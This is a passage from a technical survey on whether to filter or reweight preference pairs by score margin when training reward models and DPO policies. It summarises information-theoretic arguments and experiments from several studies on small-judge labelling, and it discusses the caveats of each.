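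The argument works better for gradients, which determine how the model changes. Treating the label as certain shifts the gradient with respect to $d$ by $1-p$. The squared shift is 0.25 at a tie and nearly 0 for a clear pair, so small-margin pairs distort training most.

Lin and colleagues also assume that $p$ is at least one half for every chosen response, so no label contradicts the majority. Their argument therefore covers overconfidence but not wrong labels. If labellers chose at random in the proportion 60 to 40, the overconfidence would average out over many similar pairs. But an AI judge that always picks the higher-scoring response labels a hundred similar 60% pairs the same way, and the policy learns a near-certain preference from them.

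In one theory, noisy labels make a learner too unsure of the preferences, while in the other, treating labels as certain makes it too sure. Lin and colleagues found that reward models trained on filtered pairs predicted preferences with more confidence but about the same accuracy.

### Why near-ties can teach the most

In the Bradley–Terry model, a single label carries an amount of information about the score gap equal to

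$$I = p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the better response wins. Statisticians call this quantity Fisher information, and doubling it halves the number of labels needed for a given precision. It is 0.25 at a gap of 0, about 0.10 at a gap of 2 and 0.02 at a gap of 4. One label on a tie is worth about fourteen on pairs with a gap of 4. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare the large-gap case to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, whose result says little about how good either of them is.

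Sun and colleagues derive a similar result for neural reward models. The error in the score gap is roughly the error in the predicted probability $p$ divided by $p(1-p)$. If the predicted probability is off by one percentage point, the reward model misjudges a gap of 0 by 0.04 and a gap of 4 by more than half a point. They therefore recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward, which supports keeping small-margin pairs. But they also assume that labellers are more accurate when the gap is larger, and show that widening the gaps improves the labels, which supports removing those pairs.

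A pair of responses close in quality is informative only if the responses differ in substance. A model learns almost nothing from a preference between two birthday greetings that differ by one comma. If one greeting is warm and long and the other is short and funny, a preference between them shows how people weigh warmth against humour. Shen and colleagues show that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, a pair's information about the weights is $p(1-p)$ multiplied by the squared difference between the two responses' features, where $p$ is the probability that one response is preferred to the other. With only one feature, a large difference in the feature also means a large gap in reward, and the product is greatest at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. With many features, large differences can cancel out in the reward, which makes the pair a very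 informative near-tie.

They tested eight ways of choosing pairs to label. They trained small reward networks that took text representations from language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters as input, and used existing "golden" reward models to label the pairs. The two methods that maximised the full expression performed best and were the most stable. Choosing the pairs closest to 50% or those with the largest predicted gap gave worse results.

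Filtering a preference dataset for large margins tends to leave pairs that match a good response with a very poor one, like a champion playing a beginner. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, raising the minimum rubric gap from 1 to 5 selected worse rejected responses but not better chosen ones. The average rating of the rejected responses fell from 3.70 to 0.92, while that of the chosen responses stayed between 5.8 and 6.0.

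### Close pairs and hidden differences

All of this assumes that the labeller's uncertainty reflects the true gap. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, drops that assumption. The theory is about human labellers with limited attention, but the mathematics applies equally to a weak judge. Ignoring any fixed bias, the log-odds of the label are $\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the true gap and the multiplier $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO) measures how much of it the labeller detects. The information about the gap becomes

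$$I = \beta^2 p(1-p).$$

When $\beta$ is 0, the label is a fair coin toss and carries no information, however large the gap. For example, a very small judge can't tell the sound proof from the faulty one, even though the difference between them is large.

When a labeller detects only a small part of the difference between two responses, it takes many labels to identify the better one. Suppose one response is better by 2, we don't know which, and the labeller detects a tenth of that gap. By Xing's bound, a procedure that picks the better response 95% of the time needs at least 82 independent labels. If the labeller detected the whole gap, the bound would be two. A reward model can't supply 82 independent labels because it returns the same scores every time for the same pair.

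### Labelling the pairs a policy is unsure about

Testing whether near-ties are more useful when the labels can be trusted requires labels that are correct by design. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) came close to such a test in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy on 10,000 preference pairs, then had it write eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, giving 28 possible pairs per prompt. For each prompt they selected the pair with the smallest implicit margin, the pair with the largest, or two responses at random. PairRM, a much smaller reward model, labelled the selected pairs, and they then trained the policy on those pairs with DPO.

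Pairs with the smallest margins worked best, pairs with the largest worked worst, and randomly selected pairs fell in between. The ranking was the same for selecting prompts across the whole dataset as for selecting pairs within a prompt. In the whole-dataset test, adding the 5,000 pairs with the smallest margins to the other 15,000 clearly improved the policy's win rate against GPT-4's answers, while adding the 5,000 with the largest margins to the rest significantly lowered it. Over three rounds of training, a policy that always learned from small-margin pairs kept improving, while one that learned from random pairs improved at first and then declined.

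Yang and colleagues also found that the policy's own margins correctly predicted PairRM's labels for 54–55% of the small-margin pairs and 61–63% of the large-margin ones. The small-margin labels therefore gave the policy more new information.

This is good evidence for the information argument, but not against filtering out pairs on which a *judge* is uncertain. The margins came from the policy and measured its uncertainty. PairRM's labels counted as correct by definition because PairRM was also the main evaluator of the policies, with GPT-4 as a second. A policy can be uncertain about pairs that its judge labels confidently, and those are the best pairs to learn from. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between implicit margins and a separate reward model's margins on UltraFeedback.

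The difference between the two margins also explains why Deng and colleagues favour pairs with large implicit margins while Yang and colleagues recommend the opposite. Yang and colleagues selected their pairs before anyone had labelled them, whereas Deng and colleagues compute the margin after labelling, as the chosen response's value minus the rejected one's. A large positive margin in their method therefore means that a second model agrees with the label, so selecting for it removes wrong labels.

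Later work has not settled whether to remove small-margin pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends selecting pairs with small implicit margins because DPO's gradient is stronger on them. But the gradient is stronger still when the margin is negative, meaning the policy disagrees with the label, and many wrong labels will be among those pairs. The paper also treats negative margins as undesirable.

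*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) argues, by contrast, that near-tied pairs pull the policy in conflicting directions. Its main evidence is that in 20–30% of pairs in popular datasets, a reward model does not score the chosen response higher. That shows a problem with reversed pairs more than with close ones. Even Pang and colleagues, who defend small-margin pairs, accept that these are more likely to be mislabelled. *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) comes closest to reconciling the two views. It treats low-gap pairs as informative when their rankings are reliable, and otherwise relies more on well-separated pairs to compensate for weak or reversed ones.

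### What else the small-margin pairs hold together

Filtering also changes which kinds of responses are compared in the training data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that a reward model's accuracy depends on the margins and on what they call connectivity. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, connectivity is low if the compared responses hardly differ in some direction that matters at test time. If a judge is confident only about factual differences, a strict filter may remove every pair that differs mainly in tone, leaving the model unable to learn which tone people prefer.

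Their lower bound on accuracy has the form

$$\text{accuracy} \ge P(|\Delta| \ge k) - \frac{C}{k^2\lambda},$$

where $\Delta$ is the true gap on test pairs, $\lambda$ is the connectivity and $C$ shrinks as the training set grows. One may use whichever $k$ gives the best bound. The first term counts the test pairs that are far enough apart to survive some estimation error, and the second limits how common larger errors are.

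In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues spread out the true scores without changing their order. This raised accuracy considerably when there were few training pairs, but the advantage faded as the number of pairs grew. Spreading the scores makes every comparison easier, whereas filtering, which is sometimes confused with it, removes the hard comparisons from training without making them easier. In another simulation, they varied the rejected responses from very bad to very good. Both extremes lowered connectivity, and low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy.

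They then trained a linear scoring layer on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. The test pairs came from UltraFeedback, and a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model labeled them.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
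| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but still beat both HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrate on safety and cover less of the test's subject matter. The effect of connectivity can't be isolated by comparing four datasets that differ in many ways, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because the test used pairs like its own. Still, the result is evidence against judging a dataset by its margins alone.

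### How fast errors grow, and how much is lost

Filtering out near-ties makes sense only if the judge's error rate rises substantially as the gap shrinks. If the judge reversed labels at the same rate for every gap, near-ties would still be the most informative pairs. When a judge reverses a fraction $f$ of the labels on exact ties, their information falls from 0.25 to $0.25(1-2f)^2$. At a reversal rate of 18%, a tie is as informative as a perfectly labelled pair with a gap of 2. At 37%, it is as informative as one with a gap of 4.

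We can use the random-error model to weigh the two effects against each other. Suppose the learner must estimate how much each of many normally distributed features matters, and weights all kept labels equally. The "worth" columns give the size of the random, unfiltered sample from which it would learn as much as from the filtered data, as a percentage of the full dataset. A value above 100% means the learner learns more from the filtered data than from the full dataset.

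| Pairs kept | Accurate judge: wrong labels | Accurate judge: worth | Noisy judge: wrong labels | Noisy judge: worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| 72% | 18% | 104% | 31% | 115% |
| 48% | 12% | 82% | 26% | 109% |
| 16% | 4% | 22% | 18% | 55% |

The learner does worse with the filter that halves the accurate judge's error rate than with no filter, though still much better than if half of the pairs were discarded at random, which would leave 48%. The same filter helps when the judge is noisy, even though it removes a smaller proportion of the errors. An accurate judge's small margin usually means a small true gap, so the filter discards real near-ties. A noisy judge's small margin is weaker evidence of the true gap, and its near-random labels dilute the better ones. The strictest filter loses too much even for the noisy judge.

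The table assumes that the judge's errors are independent from one pair to the next. This is optimistic, because a real judge's errors tend to follow patterns.

Lin and colleagues roughly measured how the error in real labels changes with the margin, using GPT-4's judgment as the standard. They sorted 512 pairs from HH-RLHF into fifths by a reward model's margin and asked GPT-4 to compare each pair twelve times. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 83% of pairs in the fifth with the largest margins, but on fewer than half in the fifth with the smallest, which is no better than chance.

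GPT-4 judged each of the smallest-margin pairs twelve times, and on about 60% of them it preferred the same response at least ten times. Some of that consistency may come from a repeated bias, but it suggests that many of the pairs had a real difference that the reward model's margin didn't reflect. Dropping small-margin pairs therefore removes bad labels, but also comparisons that a better judge could have labelled well.

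## Do reward models become more accurate when small-margin pairs are removed?

Removing pairs whose label is probably reversed can make a reward model much more accurate, but removing pairs that are merely close seems to change little. The two effects are easy to confuse because in most published experiments people supplied the labels and a reward model only measured the margin. The margin is then negative whenever the reward model gives a higher score to the response the person rejected, and a filter on low margins removes those pairs first. When a judge labels the pairs itself, it always prefers the response it scored higher, so all its margins are positive and the filter can only remove pairs that it scored as close.

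### Ten bands of preference strength

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, an early and detailed study of this question, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used the human-labelled HH-RLHF dataset. They trained ten reward models, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, on the same pairs in different random orders. They defined a pair's preference strength as the average of its ten margins. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative strength, even though all ten models had trained on those labels.

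To check the measure, they sorted held-out pairs by strength into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4's labels matched the human labels for 95.6% of the strongest group, 54.4% of pairs near zero and 16.4% of the weakest group. Judged by GPT-4's labels, most human labels in the weakest group were reversed, and those near zero were little better than chance.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues then divided the training set into ten equal bands and trained a new reward model on each band alone. The validation set kept its human labels and its close pairs. Models trained on the weakest two bands did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two scored about 50%. The other six bands produced useful models, but the strongest band did not produce the best one. The training loss for that band's model fell quickly to almost zero, which they attribute to the model learning surface patterns.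 Softening the labels, so that the model trained towards a target below 100%, improved it considerably.

Flipping the labels in the weakest two bands turned them into useful training data. Softening the labels also reduced the damage for the weakest tenth, but had almost no effect in the band between 30% and 40%, where strength is near zero.

The closest thing to a test of dropping pairs is a set of runs on progressively larger subsets, taken from either the strongest or the weakest end of the ranking. When the subsets started with the strongest pairs, accuracy held steady through training as long as no reversed pairs were included. When they started with the weakest, it took many good pairs to overcome the bad ones. This supports dropping the reversed labels, but it is weaker evidence for dropping pairs with margins near zero, since the subsets also differed in size.

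### How a test set gets easier

Applying the filter to the test set as well can raise a reward model's measured accuracy without any change in the model. For example, the simplified judge with random errors from the previous section is right on 75% of pairs. If this judge labels the test set, a new reward model that is equally accurate but makes independent errors will match 67% of the labels. Dropping the test pairs on which the judge's margin is below 1 raises the match to 76%. A model that copied the judge, mistakes included, would score 100% on both the full and filtered test sets.

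Wang, Zheng and colleagues used three validation sets, and the choice of set matters. One had the original human labels, another had GPT-4's labels, and the third contained only the pairs on which the two agreed. Going by the agreement rates above, the third set keeps nearly all of the pairs with the largest margins but only about half of those with margins near zero, so it is an easier test.

On the original set, an ordinary reward model beat the models trained with flipped or softened labels. Its accuracy peaked at about 4,500 training steps and then declined. On the other two sets, its accuracy fluctuated widely, while the models with corrected labels were stable and did better overall. Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the ordinary model was overfitting to noise in the human labels. That is plausible, but it depends on trusting GPT-4 over the crowd workers. In the weakest group,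 GPT-4 and the crowd workers disagree on 84% of pairs, so no reward model can score well on both sets of labels.

They also split the validation set into twenty bands by preference strength. The training methods' results differed mainly on the ambiguous and possibly mislabelled pairs. Models trained on corrected labels did better on the clear pairs and matched the human labels less often on the doubtful ones. This is some evidence of better accuracy on clear pairs, but the experiment has no labels reliable enough to show whether the models improved on close pairs.

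### Filtered and random subsets of equal size

Lin and colleagues avoided one of these difficulties by comparing each filtered subset with a random one of the same size. Their test set was 1,000 randomly chosen HH-RLHF pairs with human labels, 700 about helpfulness and 300 about harmlessness. They left it unfiltered, so it still included close pairs. They trained an initial reward model on all of the roughly 120,000 training pairs and ranked those pairs by the gap between the model's scores for the two responses. They then trained new reward models on the 40% to 90% of pairs with the largest gaps, in steps of ten percentage points, and others on random samples of the same sizes. The mix of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs stayed the same throughout.

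In the title of Lin and colleagues' paper, "consistent" means that the score gaps vary little across the dataset, not that a judge repeats its verdict, whichever order the responses appear in. They selected only for the largest gaps, and the variance fell as a by-product. With Mistral-7B, keeping half the pairs raised the average gap from 1.33 to 2.13 and lowered the variance from 1.07 to 0.76. The experiments therefore can't show whether low variance helps on its own.

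For the Llama-2-7B reward models, plain accuracy was about the same with filtered and random subsets. Filtering did improve "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that the reward model gives to the human's choice. The name is misleading because this number can rise just because the gaps between scores grow. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of test pairs correctly, and its scores for the two responses always differ by 1. Its calibrated accuracy is 59%. Doubling every score raises that to 65% without changing how any pair is ranked.

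It is also unclear how many of the pairs this filter removed were close rather than reversed. The published formula ignores the sign of the gap, so a pair would count as clear even if the initial model strongly contradicted its label. But Lin and colleagues mention that accuracy fell below 50% when they trained on the low end of the ranking instead. Close pairs alone should give roughly 50%, so the lower result is what we would expect if the reversed labels had ended up at the bottom.

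### Close pairs under a much stronger judge

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) most clearly separates close pairs from reversed ones. Its labels came from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, where the chosen response is the one with more net votes. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen reward model, measured the margins, and a much smaller 7-billion-parameter reward model was trained on each band of margins.

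This judge did not label any of the test sets, and its margins were not used to filter them. The human test uses votes from Chatbot Arena, and the objective test uses questions with checkable answers. GPT-4 labelled most of RMB, with human checks. RewardBench and RM-Bench cover chat, safety, and reasoning or mathematics. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Judge's margin in the training band | Human | Objective | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
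|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 to 10 | 62.8 | 64.6 | 76.6 | 85.4 | 75.2 |
| 1.6 to 2.8 | 63.4 | 64.8 | 76.9 | 85.7 | 75.8 |
| 0.7 to 1.6 | 63.4 | 64.1 | 76.4 | 84.3 | 74.9 |
| 0 to 0.7 | 62.9 | 62.4 | 76.2 | 84.5 | 74.0 |
| −1.6 to 0 | 38.1 | 36.0 | 24.9 | 20.3 | 23.7 |
| −10 to −1.6 | 37.3 | 35.0 | 23.0 | 15.8 | 24.6 |

Reward models trained on the pairs with the smallest positive margins were only slightly less accurate than those trained on pairs with larger margins. They averaged 72.0% over the five tests, against 73.3% for the best band, and the largest drop was on the objective questions. Again, the pairs with the largest margins did not produce the most accurate models. Accuracy fell sharply only when the margin was negative. Models trained on those pairs had still learned something, since reversing the predictions for the −1.6 to 0 band would raise its accuracy to 71.4%.

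Pairs with margins near zero were almost as useful for training as clear pairs here but useless in the 2024 study, probably because that study's band was centred on zero. Such a band mixes right and wrong labels in roughly equal numbers, and they cancel out. In the 0 to 0.7 band, the votes and the judge agree on every pair. If the judge had supplied all the labels, the pairs just below zero would have been flipped and would probably have been useful too. This is fairly direct evidence that a strong judge's small-margin labels are worth keeping. It may not apply to a judge with 125 million parameters, whose verdicts on close pairs may be much nearer to guesses.

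The gap in votes also made little difference to average accuracy. Reward models trained on pairs one or two votes apart averaged 70.3%, compared with 70.7% for pairs at least eleven votes apart. Models trained on the narrower gaps scored lower on RewardBench (79.9% against 85.2%) but higher on RM-Bench (75.2% against 71.1%).

*WorldPM* also tested a filter that removed only the pairs with negative margins. This raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 72.2% on pairs from another forum, Quora, and from 71.7% to 72.5% on pairs from StackExchange, which moderates its content more strictly. In a larger StackExchange run, also requiring a second reward model with 70 billion parameters to agree brought no further gain. The team decided against filtering because they thought it mostly teaches the new model to share the judge's preferences. They preferred to treat conflicting votes as real disagreement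 between people.

These before-and-after comparisons don't hold the number of pairs fixed. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a report on a language model trained to evaluate other models' answers, does. For example, it compares 20,000 pairs selected with a reward model to 20,000 selected at random, using accuracy on held-out preference datasets. Selection helped a lot on some training datasets and much less on others, so the developers decided whether to filter each dataset separately.

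### When AI models check the labels

Systems that use AI labels often filter them with another round of AI judgment. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on pairs from public datasets, many of them originally labelled by AI. Several strong language models judged each pair repeatedly, with the responses in random order, and a vote decided the label. This is a loose form of the order test, since a verdict that depends on position will tend to split the vote. The paper's reward models had at most 8 billion parameters.

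Adding this check to otherwise unverified data improved the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which Liu and colleagues say may be noise. Human checking of the data put the score 2.3 points above the starting model's. They also ran the process for eight rounds, with an existing reward model helping to filter:

| Training data after eight rounds | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
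| Unfiltered | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, with rejected labels flipped and added back | 83.0 |

The benchmarks have labels from outside this process and still contain difficult pairs, so the differences don't come from an easier test. Filtering is only part of the cause, because the human-guided versions also added verified labels and showed the judges similar human-labelled examples before each verdict.

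Liu and colleagues also checked how often people agreed with the labels that a filter kept. Agreement was 69% and 72% for two older reward models. Requiring both to agree gave 71%, so adding a second judge with similar weaknesses did not improve label quality. A better judge, a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs, reached 84%.

There is less evidence on strict order consistency, and developers use it in opposite ways. For judges that compare answers about images, *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) keeps a training pair only if the current judge picks the right answer in both orders. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) keeps only the pairs on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changes its verdict when the answers are swapped, because those pairs can teach a judge to ignore position.

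Some developers also remove pairs that a model finds easy. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) drops newly generated pairs that a baseline reward model already labels correctly with at least 80% confidence. *R3* (2025) removes every example that a 4-billion-parameter model scores correctly in all five attempts, leaving about 4,000 of 14,000. Both methods take their labels from a source other than the model whose confidence they measure. Without a separate source of labels, the hard pairs they keep would include many of the judge's mistakes.

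### Does a better score carry over to the policy?

In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, the policy improved although the reward model's accuracy did not. They used each reward model to train a policy from the same base model by reinforcement learning. GPT-4 then compared the policy's responses with the human-chosen ones on 512 test prompts. These are the win rates at the best subset size for each method:

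| Base model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

Choosing the best subset size after seeing the results makes both kinds of subset look better than they are, but Lin and colleagues report that filtering also did better at nearly every size when the subsets were equally large. Results were generally best with 50% to 60% of the pairs.

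The larger score gaps are one possible explanation. Reinforcement learning usually balances the reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so wider gaps move the policy further from that model even if the ranking of responses is unchanged. Multiplying the unfiltered reward model's scores by a constant would test this. The choice of grader may also have helped. GPT-4 agreed with the human labels far more often on the large-gap pairs, so the filter moved the training data towards GPT-4's preferences before GPT-4 graded the result.

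Wang, Zheng and colleagues also trained policies using reward models that had been trained either on corrected labels or with a loss that accounts for preference strength. (Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, found that a similar change to the loss raised accuracy by about one point.) GPT-4 clearly preferred these policies on 100 harmful prompts, and preferred them less clearly on 100 ordinary requests. Correcting the labels also made reinforcement learning more stable. None of the four methods dropped any pairs.

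A reward model's accuracy on one benchmark can be a poor guide to the quality of the policy trained with it. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with each of two reward models, an older one with 27 billion parameters and a new one with 4 billion. The older model scored higher on RewardBench, at 94.3% against 93.4%, but the new one averaged higher across seven benchmarks, at 77.8% against 71.2%. The policy trained with the new model was also better, averaging 38.2 against 34.4 on four tests of response quality.

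## What happens when a stronger policy learns only from a small model's confident labels?

Tao and Li used a very small model, OPT-125M, to label a policy's training pairs. They split about 100,000 pairs from HH-RLHF into two parts, trained OPT-125M on the human labels for one part, and had it label the other. They then trained policies of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on OPT-125M's labels. For comparison, they trained the same policies on the human labels for the same pairs.

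The two sets of labels worked about equally well. An independent reward model built on Mistral-7B scored each policy's responses to test prompts. The OPT-1.3B policy averaged 4.84 with OPT-125M's labels and 4.63 with human labels, up from about 2.2 before any training. A Mistral-7B policy averaged 7.90 and 7.19, respectively. But when Tao and Li repeated the OPT-1.3B comparison on five other random splits, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. Scores typically varied by about 0.35 between splits, more than twice the 0.14 difference between those averages. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts, it chose the policy trained on each set of labels about half the time.

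A bigger judge made little difference. When OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B were trained as judges in the same way as OPT-125M, the OPT-1.3B policies that learned from their labels were about as good as those that learned from OPT-125M's. GPT-4, which was prompted but not trained on the human labels, sometimes did worse.

### Removing the labels that contradict people

Only 60.6% of OPT-125M's labels matched the human ones. Tao and Li removed the other 39.4% to see whether the policy would improve. They repeated the test with human labels, after flipping 39.4% of them at random. The table shows the average reward of the OPT-1.3B policy.

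| Pairs used for training | OPT-125M's labels | Human labels with random flips |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4.84 | 3.91 |
| Only labels that match the human ones | 4.78 | 4.57 |
| Only labels that contradict the human ones | 4.01 | 1.53 |

Removing the random flips raised the reward by 0.66, but removing OPT-125M's disagreements with people did not raise it. Even a policy trained only on those disagreements improved considerably on the untrained model. The disagreements therefore did little damage, either because the two responses were close in quality or because the human label was wrong. Filtering out only the labels that contradict people would bring little improvement with this judge.

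The middle row also compares two equal-sized subsets in which every label matches the human one. Training on the pairs where OPT-125M agreed with people gave 4.78, and training on randomly chosen pairs gave 4.57. This hints that pairs a small judge gets right make better training data than average pairs, though the difference is smaller than the usual variation between splits.

### The most confident 30%

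Afzali and colleagues tested whether the judge's confidence could improve the same setup. They trained the judge on 30% of the HH-RLHF pairs and had it label the remaining 70%, roughly 50,000 pairs. They ranked these by score margin and trained policies on the top 30%, 50% or 75%. OPT-125M labelled pairs for OPT-1.3B, and Qwen2.5-0.5B labelled pairs for Qwen2.5-7B.

Each policy starts as a model fine-tuned to imitate the chosen responses, and DPO then trains it further. An independent reward model, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family by Liu and colleagues, scores the responses of both the starting model and the finished policy. Gold reward accuracy is the share of prompts on which the finished policy scores higher, so 50% means that DPO brought no improvement. The figures below average this measure over three datasets: the harmlessness pairs, the helpfulness pairs and the two combined.

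| Training labels | OPT-125M judging, OPT-1.3B trained | Qwen2.5-0.5B judging, Qwen2.5-7B trained |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's most confident 30% | 70.0% | 66.9% |
| Most confident 50% | 67.8% | 64.0% |
| Most confident 75% | 67.3% | 61.0% |
| All of the judge's labels | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Human labels on all the pairs | 65.7% | 60.4% |

The policies trained on the fewest preference pairs did best, beating those trained on all the judge's labels by 3.3 percentage points for OPT and 6.1 for Qwen. Training on the most confident 30% of labels beat training on the full set on all three datasets with both pairs of models, although the combined dataset overlaps with the other two and so isn't an independent test.

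Nearly all the benefit, however, came from dropping pairs the judge was moderately sure about. Dropping the least confident quarter gained 0.6 points for OPT and 0.2 for Qwen. This is odd, because if filtering helps by removing nearly random labels, dropping that quarter should help most. In the random-error model from earlier, the lightest filter was the best one for a noisy judge. Either a small judge's margins behave quite differently from those in the random-error model, or something other than cleaner labels raised the score.

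### Reweighting every pair

Filtering requires choosing a threshold, and the best one varied between datasets. Afzali and colleagues therefore prefer reweighting, using the weight $2(\sigma(m)-0.5)$ described earlier for a score margin of $m$. This weight is the judge's probability that the chosen response is better minus its probability that the rejected response is better. For two pairs with margins of 2 and 0.2, the weights are 0.76 (88% minus 12%) and 0.10 (55% minus 45%), so the first pair has almost eight times the effect on the policy at the start of DPO. In one pair from their data, a user asks for good Pixar films and both responses recommend some. The pair's weight was 0.016, so the policy learned almost nothing from it.

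At the first training step, reweighting a pair has the same effect as training towards the judge's probability, which Le and colleagues did for reward models. Later, a policy trained towards a 55% target stops once it reaches 55%, while a reweighted pair keeps pushing the policy towards certainty, only more slowly.

Averaged over both model pairs and all three datasets, reweighting reached 72.3%, against 68.5% for the top 30% and 67.5% for the top 40%. It scored higher in all six comparisons, but more than half of its total advantage over the top 30% came from the Qwen policy on the helpfulness pairs, where reweighting scored 70.8% and the top 30% scored 58.7%. In the other five comparisons, the average advantage was about two points.

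Afzali and colleagues also tried three other weights with the Qwen models:

| Weight | At a margin of 0.2 | At a margin of 2 | Gold reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2(\sigma(m)-0.5)$ | 0.10 | 0.76 | 72.7% |
| $0.2m$, at most 1 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 70.1% |
| $\sigma(m)$ | 0.55 | 0.88 | 69.4% |
| $m$, at most 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 68.4% |

The paper's own weight did best, but the rest of the table is hard to explain. The weight $\sigma(m)$ varies little between pairs, since it always lies between 0.5 and 1, so it should perform much like no weighting, which scored 60.8% in the filtering experiment. Instead it scored 69.4%, higher than training on only the top 30% of pairs. It also beat the last weight in the table, which favours confident pairs far more strongly.

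The main experiments trained larger policies, OPT-13B and Qwen2.5-14B, with three methods: DPO, a regularised variant called IPO, and rDPO, which assumes that a fixed share of the labels is flipped. They covered HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and TL;DR, which pairs Reddit posts with summaries. Gold reward accuracy averaged 69.1% with reweighting, 65.8% with human labels and 65.7% with a rerun of Tao and Li's method. On four topics from a dataset of Reddit questions and answers, reweighting scored 56.6%, only 0.8 points above the rerun.

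Afzali and colleagues stress that this method needs few human labels. A policy trained on data reweighted by a judge that had seen 20% of the human labels scored 70.3%, compared with 69.7% for one trained on all of them. The difference is tiny, but even if the two policies performed equally well, the method would save most of the cost of full human labelling.

### Two baselines for the same experiment

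The human-label results are not consistent between the filtering experiment and the main ones. On the combined HH-RLHF data, with what appears to be the same setup, Afzali and colleagues report two quite different scores for a policy trained on human labels:

| Combined HH-RLHF data | OPT-1.3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, filtering experiment | 64.4% | 61.8% |
| Human labels, main experiment | 71.5% | 71.1% |
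| Judge's most confident 30% | 67.7% | 71.3% |
| All the judge's labels, reweighted | 69.9% | 75.2% |

Training on the most confident 30% of the small model's labels easily beats the lower human-label baseline for both policies. It falls almost four points short of the higher baseline for OPT-1.3B and only ties it for Qwen2.5-7B. Whether a small model's confident labels are better than human ones therefore depends on which baseline is right.

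The comparison between reweighting and filtering has the same problem. The reweighted scores come from the main experiment and the filtered scores from the filtering experiment, where the human baseline was seven to nine points lower. If an unreported difference in setup lowered all the scores in the filtering experiment, it would also explain reweighting's 3.8-point lead and the surprisingly good result of the near-constant weight. The comparison within the filtering experiment, from using all the judge's labels to only 30% of them, is safer because those runs presumably shared a setup.

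Each of these runs used only one random seed. Afzali and colleagues divided the test prompts into three parts and reported the standard deviation of the main results across them, which ranged from about one to five points on HH-RLHF. This captures variation from the choice of test prompts but not from retraining the judge or the policy.

### What the starting model does to the score

Gold reward accuracy depends on the starting model as much as on the finished one. The starting model learns to imitate the responses labelled as chosen, so worse labels can produce a worse starting model, which is easier for the finished model to beat.

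Suppose good labels give a starting model whose responses average a reward of 5, and DPO raises this to 6. Poor labels give a starting model at 2, and DPO raises it to 4. If the improvement on individual prompts is normally distributed around its average with a standard deviation of 3, the first policy beats its starting model on 63% of prompts and the second on 75%. The second policy has the higher gold reward accuracy, although its responses are much worse.

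Some of the starting models gave answers so poor that almost any sensible answer would be better. Afzali and colleagues show one that replied to a request to summarise a Reddit post by stating that it was an assistant specialised in summarising. Another, asked how to keep a baby's teeth clean, apologised for not having the information.

A more worrying result suggests that the measure responds only weakly to label quality. In the rerun of Tao and Li's method, the Qwen2.5-0.5B judge agreed with the human labels on just 52.6% of the combined HH-RLHF pairs, barely better than guessing. Yet the Qwen2.5-7B policy trained on its labels scored 72.0%, above the 71.1% for human labels. Labels that barely match human opinion can still share a consistent tendency, such as towards a certain style, that the gold reward model may happen to score highly. Tao and Li also reported 60.6% agreement for a smaller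 judge, OPT-125M, which suggests that the rerun was a weaker version of their method and therefore an easier baseline to beat than it seems.

Two other tests avoid part of the problem. In the first, Afzali and colleagues compared two finished Qwen2.5-7B policies, one trained with reweighting and one on human labels. The gold reward model scored the reweighted policy higher on more than half of the prompts in each of four datasets. In the second, GPT-4 replaced the gold reward model. It mostly ranked the methods in the same order, with reweighting first on average, but its results differed on whether training had helped. For an OPT-13B policy trained with DPO on human labels from HH-RLHF, gold reward accuracy was 56.9%, but GPT-4 preferred the policy to its starting model only 43.9% of the time. Both tests support reweighting, but they didn't cover the filtered policies.

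### Confidence or just less training?

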